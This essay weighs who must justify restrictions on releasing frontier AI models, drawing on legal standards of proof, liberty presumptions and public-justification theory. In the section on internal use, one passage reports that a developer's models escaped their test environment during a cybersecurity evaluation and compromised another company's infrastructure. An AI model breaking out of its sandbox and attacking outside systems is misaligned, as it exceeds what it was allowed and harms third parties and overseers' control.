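# The Burden of Justification for Restricting Frontier AI Models

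## The question and the terms it needs

The outcome of a dispute over a powerful AI model often depends on which side has to justify its position. When someone proposes to keep a model from the public, either that person must justify the restriction or the developer must justify the release. A burden of justification is a duty to give sufficient reasons, and if the reasons fall short, the other side prevails. Who bears the burden matters most when evidence is incomplete, as it usually is for a new model whose abilities even its developer has only begun to test.

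Suppose a developer has built a model that speeds up medical research, but whose skill with code may also help intruders break into computer systems. The developer wants to release it, and a legislature is considering a statute that would forbid release without a licence. Early tests give grounds for concern but do not show how much an intruder would gain. It is also not entirely clear whether the model would help attackers more than defenders. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early policy paper with many academic and industry authors, that automated discovery of software flaws could help defenders more, provided they find and patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

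### Two defaults

A default determines what the developer may do when nobody has met the burden. Under a presumption of liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a basic liberal commitment, the developer may release the model unless someone shows sufficient reason to stop it. Under pre-approval, also called licensing, the developer may not release the model until it has shown an authority that there is sufficient reason to allow the release.

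The reference entry *Liberty, Presumption of* connects these defaults with two ways of writing rules. Anything a rule leaves out tends to be allowed if the rule lists prohibitions and forbidden if it lists permissions. American law has long used both defaults. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, described the law of the time as requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict an industrial chemical. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs before anyone may sell them. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, find a similar rivalry between permissive and protective approaches wherever governments regulate sectors that depend on innovation.

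### The four parts of a burden

People arguing about "the burden of proof" for AI tend to conflate four questions: who bears the burden, what that party must show, to what standard, and who judges whether that party has met it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case about a disabled child's schooling, distinguishes two burdens. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced, and the burden of production determines who must come forward with evidence at a given stage. A statute could therefore require the developer to hand over its test results and still leave a regulator to prove that the model is too dangerous. Kandala, writing on environmental law, lists three usual grounds for placing a burden: on the party that wants to change the status quo, on the party with the best access to information, or according to equity, which includes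 differences in resources and power. The developer knows the model best, so the information ground favors placing the burden on the developer. The status quo ground could place it on either side, because releasing a model and enacting a licensing statute are both changes.

What the party must show can vary just as much. A regulator might have to show only that the model can help an intruder, or that it helps more than existing tools do, or that the likely damage outweighs the medical benefit, or that no milder measure would work. Each of these is harder to establish than a capability alone. A burden on the developer needs to be defined just as carefully. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) want providers to certify security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before they sell a high-risk system. A medical model could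 be accurate and non-discriminatory and still help an intruder, so a licensing board would have to specify whether "security" covers what users do with the model. Sachs points out that a legislature could also require the proponent of a risky activity to prove that the activity's benefits exceed its costs, which would make a cost-benefit test part of a precautionary regime.

Someone then has to judge the justification, and that could be a court, an agency, the legislature, or the developer itself. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts schemes centred on the companies that build frontier models with schemes centred on the organisations that deploy them. It acknowledges a serious rationale for centring on the builders, who often know more than anyone downstream about evaluation methods and warning signs. But the builders also have a stake in the answer. *Advice and Consent for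 Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal from the legal research institute LawAI, would make the US Congress both rule-maker and judge. Congress would forbid certain government uses of AI by default and lift the prohibition itself, case by case.

### When the standard matters more than the side

Who bears the burden decides the outcome by itself only when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Schaffer*, a rare clear example, a boy's parents challenged the plan a school district had made for him. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the party seeking relief, and remarked that very few cases are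 so evenly balanced.

More often, the dispute is over the standard of proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strong a case Texas needed before it could commit a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. Everyone agreed that the state had the burden of proof. American courts use three standards: a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court chose clear and convincing evidence. It found a preponderance too weak because a person who stands to lose his liberty should not share the risk of error equally with the state. It found proof beyond a reasonable doubt too strong because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet that standard.

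An unreachable standard can defeat a developer in the same way. Van den Belt's *Biotechnology, the US-EU dispute and the Precautionary Principle* describes the French dispute over genetically modified crops, in which the campaign group Attac wanted to prohibit open-field tests until scientists had proved a "total absence of risk". No experiment can prove that, so the demand amounted to a permanent ban. Van den Belt concludes that shifting the burden to a technology's proponents makes sense only if one also specifies the standard they have to meet.

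Some arithmetic shows how far the standard can outweigh the side. Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that releasing the medical model would do unacceptable harm. If the restricter must prove such harm to a standard s, the restriction stands when p is at least s. If the developer must prove the absence of such harm to a standard s, release may go ahead when 1 − p is at least s. Suppose p is 20 per cent:

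| Who bears the burden | Confidence required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Restricter | 95% | Release |
| Restricter | More than 50% | Release |
| Restricter | 10% | No release |
| Developer | More than 50% | Release |
| Developer | 95% | No release |

A restricter who carries the burden but needs only 10 per cent confidence blocks the model, while a developer who carries the whole burden but only has to meet the balance of probabilities releases it. Someone who knew only who carried the burden would have predicted the opposite result in each case.

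The percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the judge can estimate p. If nobody has tested the model, which side bears the burden matters again, because that side must produce the evidence or lose.

### Frontier models and ways of releasing them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Anderljung and colleagues instead define it as a highly capable model that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their wording suits their aim of starting precautions before anyone has confirmed a danger. But it also means that calling a model "frontier" concedes part of the case for restricting it, which a definition based on capability alone does not do.

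Regulators also want a measurable criterion and have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order set reporting thresholds at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that compute is a poor proxy. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Skill with code is also what makes the medical model worrying, so a compute threshold might miss that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies at the frontier than particular models.

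Release means making a model available outside its developer, and it takes two main forms. In a hosted release, the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets others use it through a chat interface or an API, which lets other software send requests. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, tighten the safeguards or cut off a user. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download, run and modify them. CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, stressed that users can adapt such a model widely without getting the developer's direct permission, paying it or relying on it. A hospital could run the medical model on its own machines, next to its patients' records. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasises the drawback that access becomes permanent and widely distributed. If intruders gain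 more from the model than the tests suggested, the developer can still restrict a hosted model but cannot recall copies of open weights.

Internal use is a third situation, in which the developer runs the model for its own research or testing without releasing it. This can still harm outsiders. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A statute that only forbade release would not have covered that evaluation. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes three points at which an authority could require approval: training, publication of the weights, and access through an API.

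### A ladder of restrictions

"Restriction" covers measures that differ widely in severity. The main ones, from mildest to strongest, are disclosure, testing, staged access, liability, pre-approval, recall and a ban. The more a measure takes from developers and users, the more its proponents have to justify, for much the same reason that the Court in *Addington* required stronger proof when a person stood to lose his liberty than when he stood to lose money. The harm a measure would prevent also counts, so a severe measure can still be justified.

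Disclosure requires the developer to report what it already knows, such as how the medical model performed on intrusion tests. It takes staff time and perhaps exposes some trade secrets, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Its proponents can justify it by uncertainty about the risks, without proof of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard reducing that uncertainty as arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. Mandatory testing goes further, because the developer must find out things it might have preferred not to know. Outside evaluators also need access to the model, perhaps even to its weights, which creates a security risk.

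Staged access gives some people a model before others. Vetted laboratories, for example, might have it months before the general public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes such tiers on the ground that existing rules cover what developers must do as capability rises but barely cover who may obtain that capability. Staging delays access for people who have done nothing wrong, so its proponents have to justify both the delay and the line between tiers.

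Under liability, developers decide whether to release a model and pay for certain harms afterwards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A court judging a liability case has an actual event to examine, so it relies less on forecasts. Malgieri and Pasquale argue, however, that some wrongs are too serious for compensation to put right.

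Pre-approval delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, before any harm has occurred. Its proponents therefore have to justify delaying all of them, including models for medical work that patients would have to wait for. But refusal need not be final. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" where regulators who find the evidence of safety insufficient could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

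A recall takes away a model that people have come to rely on. Malgieri and Pasquale report that many users suffered emotional distress after Italy's data-protection authority prohibited ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023. They still think the orders were warranted, and conclude that regulators should have acted earlier. A recall can often draw on evidence from real use, but it comes too late for open-weight models.

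Under a ban, a developer has no way to get permission to release a model. Anyone proposing a ban must therefore defend the claim either that no safeguard or limit on who can use the model would make release acceptable, or that no authority could reliably identify the acceptable cases.

The order is only rough. Ruinous liability could stop more releases than a licence that an agency grants within a week.

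### Moral, political and legal burdens

A moral burden concerns what people owe one another regardless of the law. If the developer has a moral burden, it owes reasons to the people the model might expose to intrusion, and it acts wrongly if it has no such reasons. A political burden concerns what entitles a legislature to coerce the people under its laws. If nobody can meet that burden, the statute lacks legitimacy even if the police enforce it. A legal burden determines who loses before a court or an agency.

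Whether a restriction is legal and whether it is justified are separate questions. Mark and Scher argue that American courts would probably uphold a licensing scheme for model releases, even if the constitutional protection of speech covers AI development. A scheme for classifying AI research as secret would face a much harsher test, because the government would have to demonstrate a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Neither conclusion establishes whether the scheme is wise or fair. A court could also strike down an agency's licensing rule because Congress had never given the agency the power to make it, even if legislators had excellent reasons for licensing.

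Developers also restrict models. They withhold a model, refuse certain requests, or publish weights under what CDT calls Responsible AI Licenses, which permit general use but prohibit some applications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework that ties stronger controls to their models' capabilities. A state's restriction binds every developer under its jurisdiction and carries penalties, while a company's restriction covers only its own product and leaves customers free to look elsewhere. The value of that freedom depends on whether other companies offer comparable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and a medical researcher turned away by several of them may have no equivalent model to use.

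## The presumption in favour of liberty

John Locke wrote in 1689 that people are naturally free to act as they see fit "without asking leave". John Stuart Mill turned the idea into a rule for arguments in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), writing that "the burden of proof is supposed to be with those who are against liberty". He complained that his contemporaries accepted this rule in general but dropped it when the liberty of women came up. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg applied the rule to legislators, who should, other things being equal, leave citizens free rather than impose a duty on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) also counts Stanley Benn and John Rawls among the principle's modern defenders, and Gerald Gaus made it central to his political philosophy.

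The presumption protects the researcher who wants to use the medical model as well as the developer who wants to release it, whatever the law currently says. A contributor to a Liberty Fund (2018) debate gives the example of the minimum wage, which is the status quo in many countries but still restricts what employers and workers may agree on. Similarly, if a licensing statute were already in force, the presumption would still require its defenders to justify it.

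The presumption does not rule out licensing, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century supported licences for professionals, along with health, safety and fire regulations. A legislature can accept the burden of justifying a licensing statute, give its reasons, and then require each developer to prove its case when applying for a licence.

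### The argument from free and equal persons

In an example of Benn's, Alan sits on a public beach splitting pebbles. Betty may ask him what he is doing, and he may answer or not. If she asks him to *justify* it, she implies that he has done something wrong, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with splitting pebbles. If she then handcuffs him, he can demand a justification. Betty can't reply that he never justified splitting pebbles to her, because only her action interfered with the other person.

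The moral argument behind the example runs roughly as follows:

1. Persons are free and equal, so no adult has natural authority over another.
2. Someone who stops another person from acting puts her own judgement in place of that person's.
3. If she has no sufficient reason for doing so, she treats the other person as her subordinate, which contradicts the first premise.
4. Someone who acts without interfering with anybody claims no authority over others, and so owes them no reason.
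5. Therefore the person who interferes owes a reason, and the person who merely acts does not.

In *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, Gaus (2010) draws the political conclusion that lawmakers must justify coercive laws to all members of the public. He grants in a note that the presumption itself needs an argument. The premises concern persons, and the developer of the medical model is a company, so any claim it has must come from people, such as the engineers who want to publish their work and the researchers who want to use it. A legislature that blocks the release must justify that decision to them.

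Brennan and Freiman (2024), in *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, object that Benn's example proves very little. Benn describes the beach so that only Alan's freedom is at stake, and any moral concern would be decisive if it were the only one. Suppose instead that the only relevant fact about an act were that it would cause a stranger pain. Anyone who wanted to do it would owe a reason, so the example would seem to establish a presumption against causing pain. The medical model affects researchers' freedom, patients' health and the security of hospital networks, so it is unlike either example.

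This objection damages the example more than the conclusion. In a 2016 passage that the blogger DBx (2021) reproduces in *Quotation of the Day*, Jason Brennan himself had defended the presumption on a different ground, writing that everyday morality already presumes that people may live as they see best without asking permission. The numbered argument does not depend on the beach example either. Its doubtful step is the fourth premise, which is true of a man with pebbles but may be false of a company that releases a tool useful to intruders.

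### De Jasay's argument from logic

Anthony de Jasay, an economist and political philosopher, wanted a presumption that did not depend on valuing liberty at all. In *Liberalism, Loose or Strict* (2005) he complains that a liberalism founded on the love of liberty ends up trading liberty against security, equality and whatever else people value. He derives the presumption instead from the difference between proving a claim and disproving it:

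1. An act is free unless there is a sufficient reason against it.
2. People can come up with indefinitely many possible reasons against any act.
3. The actor can refute these one at a time, but others will always remain, so she can never prove that the act is harmless.
4. An objector who has a specific reason can prove it.
5. It makes no sense to give a burden to someone who cannot possibly meet it.
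6. Therefore the objector bears the burden.

To ask the actor for proof of harmlessness is, in de Jasay's words, "a violation of elementary logic".

He illustrates this in *Freedom from a Mainly Logical Perspective*, a paper from the same year, reproduced at length in the Swedish blog post *Argument för frihet* (Ordning och anarki, 2011). Someone proposes to feed a huge haystack to priceless racehorses, and a challenger claims that there is a needle in it. The proposer would have to examine countless wisps of hay to refute the claim, while the challenger only has to find one needle to prove it. De Jasay contrasts the haystack with a bag of marbles that people believe to be all white. Either side can settle the matter by emptying the bag, so logic does not determine who bears the burden of proof, and it should go to whichever side can check more easily.

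On the medical model, de Jasay's argument works well up to a point. A legislator suggests that an intruder could use the model against a hospital, and the developer shows that the hospital's systems would hold. The legislator then suggests a water utility, then a bank, then an attack combining the model with another tool. The developer may have a good answer every time and still never finish, whereas the legislator could make a serious case with a single test in which the model breaks into a copy of a hospital network where existing tools fail. De Jasay is therefore right about demands for proof of harmlessness, such as Attac's over genetically modified crops.

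Regulators seldom have to ask for proof that a product is free of every possible hazard. Aircraft certification lists possible failures and sets a tolerable probability for each, about one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective for the uses on the label. A legislature could likewise ask the developer to show that its model gives a moderately skilled intruder no more than a stated amount of help with a stated list of attacks. The developer can prove such a claim by working through the list, just as one could check every marble in de Jasay's bag. The burden should therefore fall on whoever can do the checking most easily, which again points to the developer.

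De Jasay could answer that nobody can complete the list of hazards for a general-purpose model. An aircraft has known parts and a narrow job, and a drug's label states its approved uses. The medical model accepts any text that its users type, and they will combine it with tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. A regulator may therefore keep raising new hazards after the developer has passed every test. This seems to be a good argument against a regulator who can add hazards indefinitely, but it is weaker against one who must publish the list in advance and grant the licence once the developer has worked through it. Drugs also cause harms that nobody listed, and agencies approve them without requiring proof that they are harmless, then withdraw them when such harms come to light.

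An open list of possible harms makes the objector's task harder too. De Jasay notes that a challenger does best if he knows where in the haystack to look, but with a new model neither side may have thought of the hazard that matters. Under his rule the release then goes ahead, and if the weights are open, nobody can recall them. A horse owner who could not search a haystack for a needle would probably buy other hay rather than assume it was safe.

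Sometimes a developer can answer many objections with one argument. Ordning och anarki rules out powerful magnets as cheating in its haystack example, but a magnet is what the owner needs, and a general argument serves the developer in the same way. If the developer can show that the model writes attack code no better than tools that anyone can already download, it has answered every objection that depends on better attack code, including those that nobody has raised yet. Mathematicians similarly prove that no even number above two is prime by noting that all of them are divisible by two, without checking each one. The third premise therefore does not follow from the second, because a general argument, if there is one, can answer countless objections.

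The objector's task is also more open-ended than it looks. He has to prove a *sufficient* reason against the act, and a reason is sufficient only if the reasons in favour do not outweigh it. Suppose the legislator proves that the model helps intruders. The developer replies that it helps defenders patch their systems, then that it speeds up the search for new antibiotics, then that it helps small clinics that cannot afford specialists. The possible benefits are as endless as the possible harms, so if an endless supply of replies makes a burden impossible to meet, the legislator cannot meet his either.

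De Jasay says that the presumption of innocence has the same source as the presumption of liberty, because an accused person cannot disprove every possible ground of guilt. But someone accused of a particular theft can sometimes disprove the charge, for example with an alibi, and courts presume innocence in those cases too. A more natural explanation is the moral one that convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong.

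### Where the logic reverses

De Jasay (2003), in *Permission, Prohibition, Presumption*, concedes that the same reasoning can produce a presumption against liberty. Jacqueline wants to do something that no rule mentions, and Digby objects. If the rules are prohibitions, Jacqueline cannot refute every possible objection, so Digby must prove one. If the rules are permissions, Digby cannot refute every possible reason for permitting her act, so Jacqueline must produce one. The second case applies to licensing, which is a system of permissions.

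He breaks the tie by comparing the assumptions behind the two systems. A system of prohibitions starts with acts that have no rule attached to them and forbids some. A system of permissions requires assuming that every act starts out forbidden, and a universal prohibition of that kind is nonsense. That is a fair objection to a society in which people need permission for everything. It does not apply to a licensing statute for frontier models, which covers one class of acts and leaves the rest alone. The legislature enacts that prohibition on a recorded date, so no one has to assume that it already existed.

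De Jasay's logic would also create a presumption in favour of the legislature's decision to require licences. Passing a statute is an act, and people can raise indefinitely many objections to it, so by his own reasoning the opponents of licensing would have to prove that the statute is wrong. Ordning och anarki raises a similar but more general worry, that the method would let almost any moral principle serve as a starting point. To explain why a statute needs justification and releasing a model does not, de Jasay would have to say that coercing people differs morally from leaving them alone, which is a premise of the moral argument he hoped to do without.

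### Whether liberty is anyone's default

The moral argument has its own critics. Liberty Fund's *Finding Fault with the Default Theory*, a contribution to a debate about David Hume, denies that liberty as such is any society's default. It argues that some societies strongly protect liberties they have defined in particular ways, but that even they sometimes reverse the burden, as when US authorities confiscate property and leave the owner to prove that no tax was due. Thomas Hobbes put peace first and treated liberty as whatever the law left open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Rawls, who endorses a presumption of liberty, starts from an equal distribution of income and wealth.

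Mill's presumption in favour of liberty is a claim about how people should argue, and he was complaining about a society that ignored it, so counterexamples from tax law do not refute it. They do make it harder to justify presuming in favour of liberty rather than some other value. A Hobbesian would start from the security of a hospital's network and ask the developer to show that releasing a model would not compromise it. Pointing out that people are used to being free would not answer him.

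People seem able to learn either default. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) taught volunteers small sets of rules and asked about cases the rules did not cover. Those taught prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed. One reasoned that a rule would have mentioned the Green Barn if it were off limits. Those taught permissions tended to infer the opposite, although in the first study, with 114 participants, their answers did not differ significantly from chance. In a later study with 93 participants, those taught both kinds of rule differed sharply from the permission group but only slightly from the prohibition group. Brennan and Freiman deny that these results vindicate Gaus's presumption. Still, the experiments suggest that a legislature that regulated AI by listing permitted models would teach people to regard unlisted models as forbidden.

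Gaus and Nichols also favour liberty because open societies constantly face new situations, which people can explore more effectively if they don't have to wait for a rule. Meany (2026), in *Liberty Does Not Require Permission*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that officials tend to demand evidence that only the attempt can produce. A licensing board might ask for proof of a model's medical benefits, which nobody can provide until doctors use it. This is a serious argument against pre-approval, but it depends on being able to stop experiments that go badly. It therefore supports a presumption in favour of release much more strongly for hosted models, which the developer can withdraw, than for open weights.

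### Trivial and vital liberties

The presumption also doesn't distinguish between liberties. A patient who wants to ask the medical model about a rare disease gets the same initial protection as a games studio that wants it to write dialogue. Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, objected that a presumption covering every freedom alike, however trivial, is implausible. *The Problem of Political Freedom* (1986), a chapter of Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*, likewise rejects the presumption because it gives no basis for distinguishing important freedoms from unimportant ones.

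Ronald Dworkin attacked a stronger idea, that people have a general *right* to liberty. In his sense of a right, a government may not override one merely because doing so would serve the general interest. When New York makes Lexington Avenue one-way, it restricts drivers' liberty, and smoother traffic is reason enough. So drivers have no right to liberty as such. *Does Ronald Dworkin Take Rights Seriously?* (1982) sets out his alternative, which derives particular liberties from a right to equal concern and respect. A hostile review, Reason's *Taking Rights Seriously*, replies that the government may have no right to run the traffic on Lexington Avenue at all, though few people would go that far to save a general right to liberty.

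Dworkin's example does not refute a mere presumption, since the city can offer smoother traffic as a reason. But it shows how easy the presumption must be to overcome if it protects every liberty with the same strength. A presumption strong enough to stop a legislature from censoring a medical journal would also stop a city from creating one-way streets, so one that allows one-way streets gives the journal very little protection.

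Defenders of the presumption reject the charge that it is indiscriminate. *Liberty, Presumption of* compares the charge to condemning an umbrella because it keeps the rain off ordinary people as well as the great and the good. It adds that ranking liberties would give somebody the power to decide which ones count for more. Meany agrees, and would protect the freedom to sell fidget spinners as readily as the freedom to write a scholarly book. This answers the objection that trivial liberties get too much protection, but not the worry that vital ones get too little.

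Meany does address this, since he also holds that a more severe interference needs a stronger justification. But severity is hard to judge without asking what people lose. A six-month wait for a licence is a nuisance to the games studio and may be a disaster for the patient. A legislature that takes that difference into account has begun to rank liberties.

### The liberty of everyone else

An intruder who uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers takes away the staff's freedom to do their work and the patients' freedom to obtain treatment. The presumption covers those people too. Meany limits it to conduct consistent with everyone else's equal freedom, and in Benn's example, Alan had done nothing to interfere with Betty. If the release leads to intrusions, the legislature has to weigh the liberty of the developer and its users against the liberty of third parties, rather than against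 some other value.

The developer can object that the intruder interferes with the hospital and the developer does not. Isaiah Berlin's negative conception of liberty gives this objection some support, because he holds that coercion implies deliberate interference by other people, and the developer does not intend to shut down a hospital. Philip Pettit's republican conception is more favourable to the hospital, because it defines people as unfree when they are defenceless against someone else's arbitrary power, even if nobody uses that power. It does not always favour restriction, though, because a licensing board that could refuse models on a whim would also hold arbitrary power.

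*Moralizing Liberty* would resolve the conflict by defining liberty to cover only permissible actions. Anything else is licence, in the old sense of abused freedom. It argues that only a conception of this kind can support the presumption. The presumption would then never have applied to a release that wrongs the hospital. But a legislature would need to know whether the release wrongs the hospital before it could tell whether the presumption applies, and people disagree about the medical model because they do not know that. On any of these definitions, the presumption can still require some evidence linking this particular model to the intrusions that people fear.

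### How much it takes to rebut the presumption

All of this leaves open how strong a reason has to be. Let R be the strength of the reasons for restricting the medical model, F the strength of the reasons for leaving the developer and its users free, and m an extra margin in favour of liberty. The presumption could then mean any of the following:

| The restriction is justified when | What the presumption does |
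|---|---|
| R > 0 | Blocks only restrictions that have no reason behind them |
| R > F | Decides ties in favour of release |
| R > F + m | Blocks some restrictions that a plain weighing of reasons would allow |

The presumption is almost worthless if any reason can rebut it. The early tests give grounds for concern, so R is above zero and the legislature wins, however strong F is and however many patients the model might help. The developer would do better with no presumption and an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would at least count the medical benefits.

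Some defenders come close to this, apparently without noticing. *Liberty, Presumption of* accepts two kinds of sufficient cause against an act: a high enough probability that it would significantly harm others, and an applicable rule that prohibits it. Under the second, the mere existence of a licensing statute would rebut the presumption, which would then protect the developer only against officials who act without any rule.

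Feinberg's version favours liberty only when other things are equal, so it is a tie-breaker and would seldom change a decision. Mill asks for somewhat more in *The Subjection of Women*, where he describes the accepted principle as allowing only restraints that the general good *requires*. A ban on the medical model would fail that test if staged access prevented the same intrusions.

Neither argument for the presumption determines how large m should be. De Jasay's logic, even if it were sound, would establish only who has to give a reason. The argument from free and equal persons requires a sufficient reason but doesn't define "sufficient". So anyone who wants a strong presumption for the medical model has to explain what its users would lose without it, and why that loss should count for more than the same amount of harm to a hospital.

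## Whether the law or the reasons for it must be publicly justified

A legislature may have an excellent reason for licensing frontier models that many citizens reject. Philosophers who require public justification think this matters because, in their view, a state may coerce people only when each of them has reason to accept what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a standard form of the principle. Roughly, a coercive law is publicly justified when every member of the public has a sufficient reason to endorse it, though different people may have different reasons. A reason is sufficient for someone if it favours the law and nothing else she has reason to believe or value defeats it.

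The principle concerns what each person would have reason to accept if she were adequately informed, reasoned well and wanted to live with others on fair terms. Philosophers idealise the public in this way because, if people's actual opinions counted, one citizen could block every law out of spite or confusion. The principle remains demanding because even these idealised people would disagree. People who think freely and carefully arrive at different religions, values and priorities, which Rawls called reasonable pluralism. If everyone must have a reason to accept a licensing law, a single thoughtful opponent is enough to defeat it.

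### Lister's two models

Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, pointed out that one can apply this test either to a law or to the reasons for it. On what he calls the coercion model, the state may enact a law only if every qualified person has sufficient reason to accept it. On the reasons-for-decisions model, every qualified person must be able to accept the reasons behind the decision. If someone reasonably rejects a reason, legislators must leave it out of their deliberations, but they may still pass the law on other grounds.

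The philosopher Kevin Vallier, who reviewed Lister's later book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that the two models admit different kinds of reasons. On the coercion model, people's reasons can be as diverse as their worldviews, but each person's reasons must be conclusive for her. A religious reason counts as long as others can see that it is good by the believer's own standards. On the reasons-for-decisions model, citizens must share the reasons, but the reasons may be inconclusive. The state may then coerce someone who accepts every reason offered for a law but thinks that, on balance, they do not support it.

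Vallier notes that one could also require conclusive shared reasons or accept inconclusive diverse ones. An argument for admitting religious reasons therefore does not by itself show that anyone should have a veto.

### A licensing law and three citizens

Suppose three citizens disagree about the bill to license frontier models. Nora expects such models to cause a catastrophe, probably by helping intruders shut down hospitals and power grids. Tom has read the same test results and thinks the risk is speculative. Miriam believes that a machine made to imitate the human mind usurps God's role, and that nobody should build one. All three are well informed and want fair terms with the others. They compare the licence with having no AI law, and with a narrower bill that would only require developers to run certain tests:

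| Rank | Nora | Tom | Miriam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licence | Testing duty | Licence |
| 2 | Testing duty | No AI law | Testing duty |
| 3 | No AI law | Licence | No AI law |

On the coercion model, the licensing bill goes through these steps:

1. Each citizen compares the licence with no AI law, using her or his own values.
2. Nora accepts the licence because it would make a catastrophe less likely.
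3. Miriam accepts it because it would mean fewer of the machines she objects to. She and Nora share no reason, but they don't have to.
4. Tom rejects it, because he thinks that making patients wait for medical models would do more harm than the intrusions Nora fears.
5. The bill fails, the default is no AI law, and developers may release their models.

Tom would have this veto even if a million people disagreed with him. Nora has no matching power to stop a release, because the veto applies only to laws and a release is not one. The veto doesn't help her, since she wants a law passed.

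Miriam also has a veto, and might use it against the licence. A licence is an official permission, and if she thinks it worse for the state to authorise these machines than to say nothing about them, she will rank the licence below no AI law. She will then block, on theological grounds, a safety measure that Nora wants for entirely secular reasons. But Miriam could not use the same theology to get a ban, because Tom would need a reason of his own to accept one. Boettcher (2017), in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification*, calls this version of public justification asymmetric, since one person's reason may be enough to defeat a law but is not enough to justify it.

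On the reasons-for-decisions model, the same bill goes differently:

1. Legislators collect the reasons that citizens offer.
2. They ask which of these all three could accept as reasons. Protecting hospitals passes, as does treating patients sooner. Miriam's claim about God's role does not, so legislators set it aside.
3. They weigh what is left and vote.
4. If the shared reasons can plausibly support a licence, the statute is legitimate, even though Tom thinks they count against it. If the majority votes the bill down on shared reasons, that is legitimate too.

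Nobody can veto the statute under this procedure. Tom can have Miriam's religious argument excluded, but he can't exclude Nora's concern for hospitals, because he shares it. Miriam keeps her vote and can argue about hospitals like everyone else. An opponent of the bill who rejected licensing because he believed that humanity has a sacred duty to create greater minds would also have to leave that argument out. If Miriam's argument were the legislature's only ground for banning frontier models altogether, the ban would fail, because legislators would have no reason left to support it.

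### A narrow testing duty

The narrower bill requires a developer to run a published list of intrusion tests and report the results, after which it may release its model. Tom objects to licensing because he thinks the evidence is thin, and tests would add to the evidence without much burden. He therefore has reason to prefer the testing duty to no AI law, as do Nora and Miriam, so the bill is publicly justified on the coercion model. It would not be if the tests took a year, or if outside evaluators needed copies of the weights and Tom thought the evaluators would leak them.

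The bill is easier to justify under the reasons-for-decisions model, because all three can accept uncertainty about a serious danger as a reason. So the choice between Lister's models matters a great deal for licensing but hardly at all for testing.

Now suppose Tom comes to rank licensing below testing but above no AI law. All three citizens then prefer either bill to no AI law. Gaus, the leading defender of the coercion model, would place both bills in what he calls the eligible set and let a fair procedure such as majority vote choose between them. Each citizen only has to think a law is better than having no law on the matter, not that it is the best one available.

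Lister doubts that a defender of the coercion model can stop there. A licence coerces developers more than a testing duty does. If all coercion needs justification, so does the additional coercion. Everyone would then have to prefer the licence to the testing duty as well as to no AI law, and Tom does not prefer it to the testing duty. Gaus rejects this incremental test because some people think the benefits of coercion appear only once there is enough of it. Nora could be one of them if she thinks tests without any power to refuse a release are worse than nothing, because they would reassure the public without stopping anyone. Lister replies that the testing duty would then be ineligible too under the incremental test.

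Nora blocks the testing duty, and Tom blocks the licence because he prefers the testing duty. Oddly, the legislature ends up with no AI law, although all three citizens would rather have the licence than nothing. Gaus is right to avoid this outcome, but his way of avoiding it requires Tom to accept a good deal of coercion he thinks unnecessary, as long as it comes in the same statute as coercion he thinks worthwhile.

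### Why Gaus and Vallier want the law itself to pass

Gaus objects to giving the state the power to override Tom because the state enforces its decisions with force or the threat of it. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he adds an argument from religious toleration. Liberals concluded centuries ago that even a ruler certain of God's will had no right to impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Gaus thinks philosophers should show the same restraint about their theories of justice, which are just as controversial.

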